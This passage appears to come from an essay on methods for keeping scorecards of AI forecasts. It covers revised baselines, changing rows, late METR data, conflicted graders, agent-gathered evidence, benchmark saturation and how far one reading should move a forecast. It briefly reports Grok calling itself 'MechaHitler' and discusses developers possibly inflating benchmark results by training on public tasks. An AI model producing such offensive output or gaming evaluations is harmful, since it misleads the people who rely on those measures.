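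Some of these rows can be kept if the resolution rule includes a fallback. For persuasion, the fallback could have been an outside experiment on how often AI changes people's minds, to be used if OpenAI stopped publishing a level. The keeper would then treat the fallback as a new series. Archiving a copy of the source at each update also helps, since a company that announces a review of its framework may soon replace the page.

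### Revised estimates of the past

Lowering a starting estimate can make progress look slow even if every new reading is higher than the last. This happened to uplift in the gradings of *AI 2027*, after METR's trial led the AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of the starting level. The AI Futures Project thinks this arguably makes its own grade unfairly harsh.

The remedy is to store what each estimate was on each date. With the invented uplift figures from the discussion of pace, the record would look like this:

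| Period described | As estimated in April 2025 | As estimated in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| February 2026 | 1.50 (forecast) | 1.32 |

Each column shows growth as people understood it at the time, and each row shows how much an estimate was revised. Comparing the original 1.30 with the later 1.32 mixes growth with revisions, so whoever keeps the scorecard should check that the baseline and the current reading come from the same column before calculating growth.

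The original 1.30 should stay in the log, because it shows that the forecasters overestimated the starting level.

### Rows that change between gradings

In August, the AI Futures Project removed the scenario's predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 and for compute in late 2025 from the scorecard. It also left out the leading Chinese company's compute because it lacked data. It made separate estimates of uplift to grade the prediction about public systems and the one about internal systems, after using a single estimate for both in February.

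These changes pull the average in different directions. SWE-bench had been far behind schedule, so removing it raises the pace, whereas compute had been mostly on schedule, so removing compute rows tends to lower it. An invented scorecard shows how a keeper can separate such effects:

| Step | Rows | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| First grading | 10 | 65% |
| Remove two old rows, each at 25% | 8 | 75% |
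| Enter six months of new data | 8 | 78% |
| Split a row at 60% into two, at 60% and 30% | 9 | 73% |

The published pace would rise by eight points, but only three of those points come from new data. Without the table, which takes a few minutes to make, readers will attribute all eight to AI progress.

There is a good case for removing a row once its deadline has passed, since a benchmark target from mid-2025 is of little use for judging progress in mid-2026. But if the row missed its target, removing it also drops that miss from the scorecard's average. The keeper can solve this by archiving old rows and publishing two averages, one for the active rows and one for every row the scorecard has ever had.

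The group also wondered whether it had chosen the wrong measure of public salience, where its prediction was furthest off. It thinks AI has become much more prominent in people's minds over the past year, although the survey it used shows no increase. The group may be right, but people rarely question a measure that confirms what they expected, so the keeper should ask whether the group would have doubted the survey if it had shown a large rise. The original row should stay, and the keeper can add a better measure beside it with its own baseline.

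### Late and secret data

METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some releases. After its May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. A flat line on the chart could therefore mean that no new model beat the record or that METR hadn't tested a model that did.

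Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR did not add it to the chart until 3 February 2026. A row that closed on 31 December would have missed it. The resolution rule should allow a fixed wait, such as three months, for measurements of systems released before the deadline.

Secrecy is harder to fix, because the missing figure may never be published. In February, the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but described its uncertainty as extremely wide. If this estimate were entered as a reading, it would look like a finding that training runs had stopped growing. It belongs in a note, and the reading field should show the last disclosed figure and its age. A reasonable rule is to mark a reading as stale once it is older than the signpost's usual doubling time, which is about four months for time horizons.

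### Graders with a stake

The people who grade AI forecasts have often made those forecasts, published rival ones or built the scorecard. The AI Futures Project, for example, grades its own scenario. FutureSearch's forecasters had expected slower progress than the scenario team did. FutureSearch (2026) says that the team moved towards its view during 2025 and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back in early 2026. Conflicts of interest can also affect data sources. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4. Epoch AI discloses both arrangements and says it kept full editorial independence in the Grok evaluation. A scorecard should at least disclose such interests, and preferably also have a second grader with no stake in the result.

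A grader's stake in the result can affect the grade most when a prediction is vague. *AI 2027* has coding agents taking instructions through Slack and Teams. Its authors judged the spirit of this prediction correct, but doubted that people used agents especially heavily there. The scenario also has companies "frequently" updating their models. The authors counted more frequent releases in its favour, but one reader had taken "frequently" to mean daily or weekly retraining and would have given a B or B−.

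Footnotes can also affect how a prediction is scored. The scenario predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and a footnote limited this to behaviour that users hadn't prompted. In July 2025, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it. The AI Futures Project lists this as a potential counterexample and leaves the verdict open, which seems right. For such claims, the scorecard's keeper can record separate verdicts on the literal wording and the apparent intention. It is best to write down what would count as a failed prediction before searching for evidence.

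Choosing a data source after the event has the same effect as choosing an interpretation after it. In spring 2026, Lifland considered company valuations about on trend with the scenario's figure of $1 trillion for April. OpenAI and Anthropic had each passed $1 trillion in private share trading, but OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, which missed the target. Lifland may be right that private trading is more up to date, but the scorecard row should have named its source in advance.

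A grader can also limit hindsight bias by stating in advance what evidence would change a verdict. The consultant in Hamburg who tracks *AI 2027* includes such conditions for every prediction, and Edison published them for his verdicts on *Situational Awareness*. The conditions work only if they are about equally strict in both directions. Edison's condition for open models is uneven, because he graded the prediction as wrong at a gap of three to six months but would reopen the verdict only at a gap of about 18 months. A more even rule might be to reopen the verdict if the gap exceeded 12 months at two successive quarterly updates.

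Requiring two readings is sensible because single readings are noisy. If measurement error alone has a 20% chance of pushing a reading across the line, it has a 4% chance of doing so twice in a row, assuming the errors are independent. The drawback is a delay of one update, which matters more for a row about dangerous capabilities than for one about market share.

People with a stake in a verdict can still help get the facts right. After Kokotajlo and Lifland replied to Steve Newman's post about their 17% uplift figure, he added marked corrections and said he should have contacted them before publishing. The scorecard's keeper can send draft verdicts to the forecasters concerned and ask them to point out factual errors, while still making the final decision.

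### Evidence gathered by AI agents

AI agents make frequent updates affordable. The Hamburg tracker, for example, began with monthly agent runs and now has weekly ones.

Having the consultant approve each change guards against wrong changes better than missed ones. Checking 53 predictions every week makes about 2,750 checks a year. If the agents wrongly propose a change in 1% of them and he catches nine out of ten mistakes, about three wrong changes a year will still get through. But he can't catch changes the agents miss, because they send him nothing to approve. If a row stays the same for months while related rows move, the agents may have missed a change.

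A keeper can reduce both errors by requiring a link, a date and the exact passage for each claim, and by telling a separate agent to look only for evidence against the current verdict. At each update, the keeper should also pick a few unchanged rows at random and search for evidence on them without the agents. The keeper should log rejected proposals, since a long run of similar rejections points to a fault in the instructions. For rows about an AI company, the agent should preferably run on another company's model.

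Epoch AI divided the work well in its review of FrontierMath. AI flagged suspect problems, and Epoch AI warned publicly that most of the flags were probably valid. It changed no scores until people had finished checking.

### Measures that companies train for

Training for a benchmark can distort its results most when they depend on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the record time horizons of 2025 lay between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original set had 14 tasks. A developer that improved its model at a handful of similar tasks could have moved it well up the chart, even without intending to.

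One test is to compare public tasks with private ones. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most models changed by 5% to 10%. A drop that large could mean that Anthropic had trained the model on the public tasks, but the company told METR that it hadn't. METR suspects that the gap mainly reflects how much a few tasks can matter, because almost all of it came from a few machine-learning problems of a type the model generally does well on. A gap like this is a reason to publish both figures, but it isn't enough to accuse a developer of training on the tasks.

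If the gap persists across several models from one developer, or if scores rise while those on related private tests stay flat, the keeper should note this in the row and give that row less weight.

### Retiring a row

A row stops being useful when no plausible next reading would change anyone's forecast. For a benchmark, this happens somewhat below 100%, when the remaining gap is about as large as the measurement error or the share of faulty questions.

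Keepers should look for a successor long before then. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated, but a new set didn't arrive until November. Starting early also creates the overlap needed for splicing.

Models saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier even faster. On the day the corrected version came out, Claude Fable 5 solved all but five of the 41 private problems, or 88%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

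A possible successor is FrontierMath Erdős, in which Epoch AI (2026) gives models open mathematical problems from a public collection. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Epoch AI lists every known solution, including those found without AI, and 17 of the problems now have one. As of 29 October, all the solutions were more recent than the training data of any model tested, so no model could have learned them in training. That won't remain true, so a row based on this benchmark would need to exclude problems solved before a new model's training data ends. The $300 limit also buys more computing each year, so rising scores will partly reflect falling prices.

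To replace a row, the keeper records its final reading, the date and the reason for retiring it, and settles any open forecasts under the original rule. The new row starts with its own baseline and no history. The keeper should leave it out of the overall pace until it has at least two readings, because a single reading can't show how fast it is changing.

### How far one reading should move a forecast

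Suppose the best model should have a 20-hour time horizon by now on the fast path and a 10-hour one on the slow path, and a new reading is 20 hours. METR's 95% intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the reading is about 7.4 times as likely on the fast path, and a forecaster who gave that path a 30% probability should raise it to 76%.

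The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wider, from 5 to 66 hours, or roughly a factor of four in each direction. With errors that large, the same 20-hour reading is only 1.6 times as likely on the fast path, so she should raise her probability of that path to 41%. Both calculations assume that each path predicts an exact horizon. The predictions actually overlap, so she should change her estimate even less.

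METR's intervals also leave out some sources of error. METR thinks noise in its task-length estimates may have inflated the best models' 50% horizons, so that they should be cut by about 30%, though it can't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. The fitting method can also lengthen a model's estimated horizon when the model fails short tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve fitted the data better.

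*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's data show the trend over several years but not over shorter periods. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months apart, and their intervals overlap substantially even though the later model was clearly better. This criticism is slightly unfair, because METR gives models largely the same tasks, so some of the error cancels when it compares them. But the advice to wait for several readings before announcing that progress has sped up or slowed down is sound.

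Before forecasters react to a change, they also need to check the log to see what kind of change it is. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing faster doubling times in METR's data. Some of that extra speed came from METR's new tasks, not from newer models. He still had a reason to move his date, because METR considers the new task set better than the old one. But a better measurement of the past is evidence that progress had been faster all along, not that it had just sped up.
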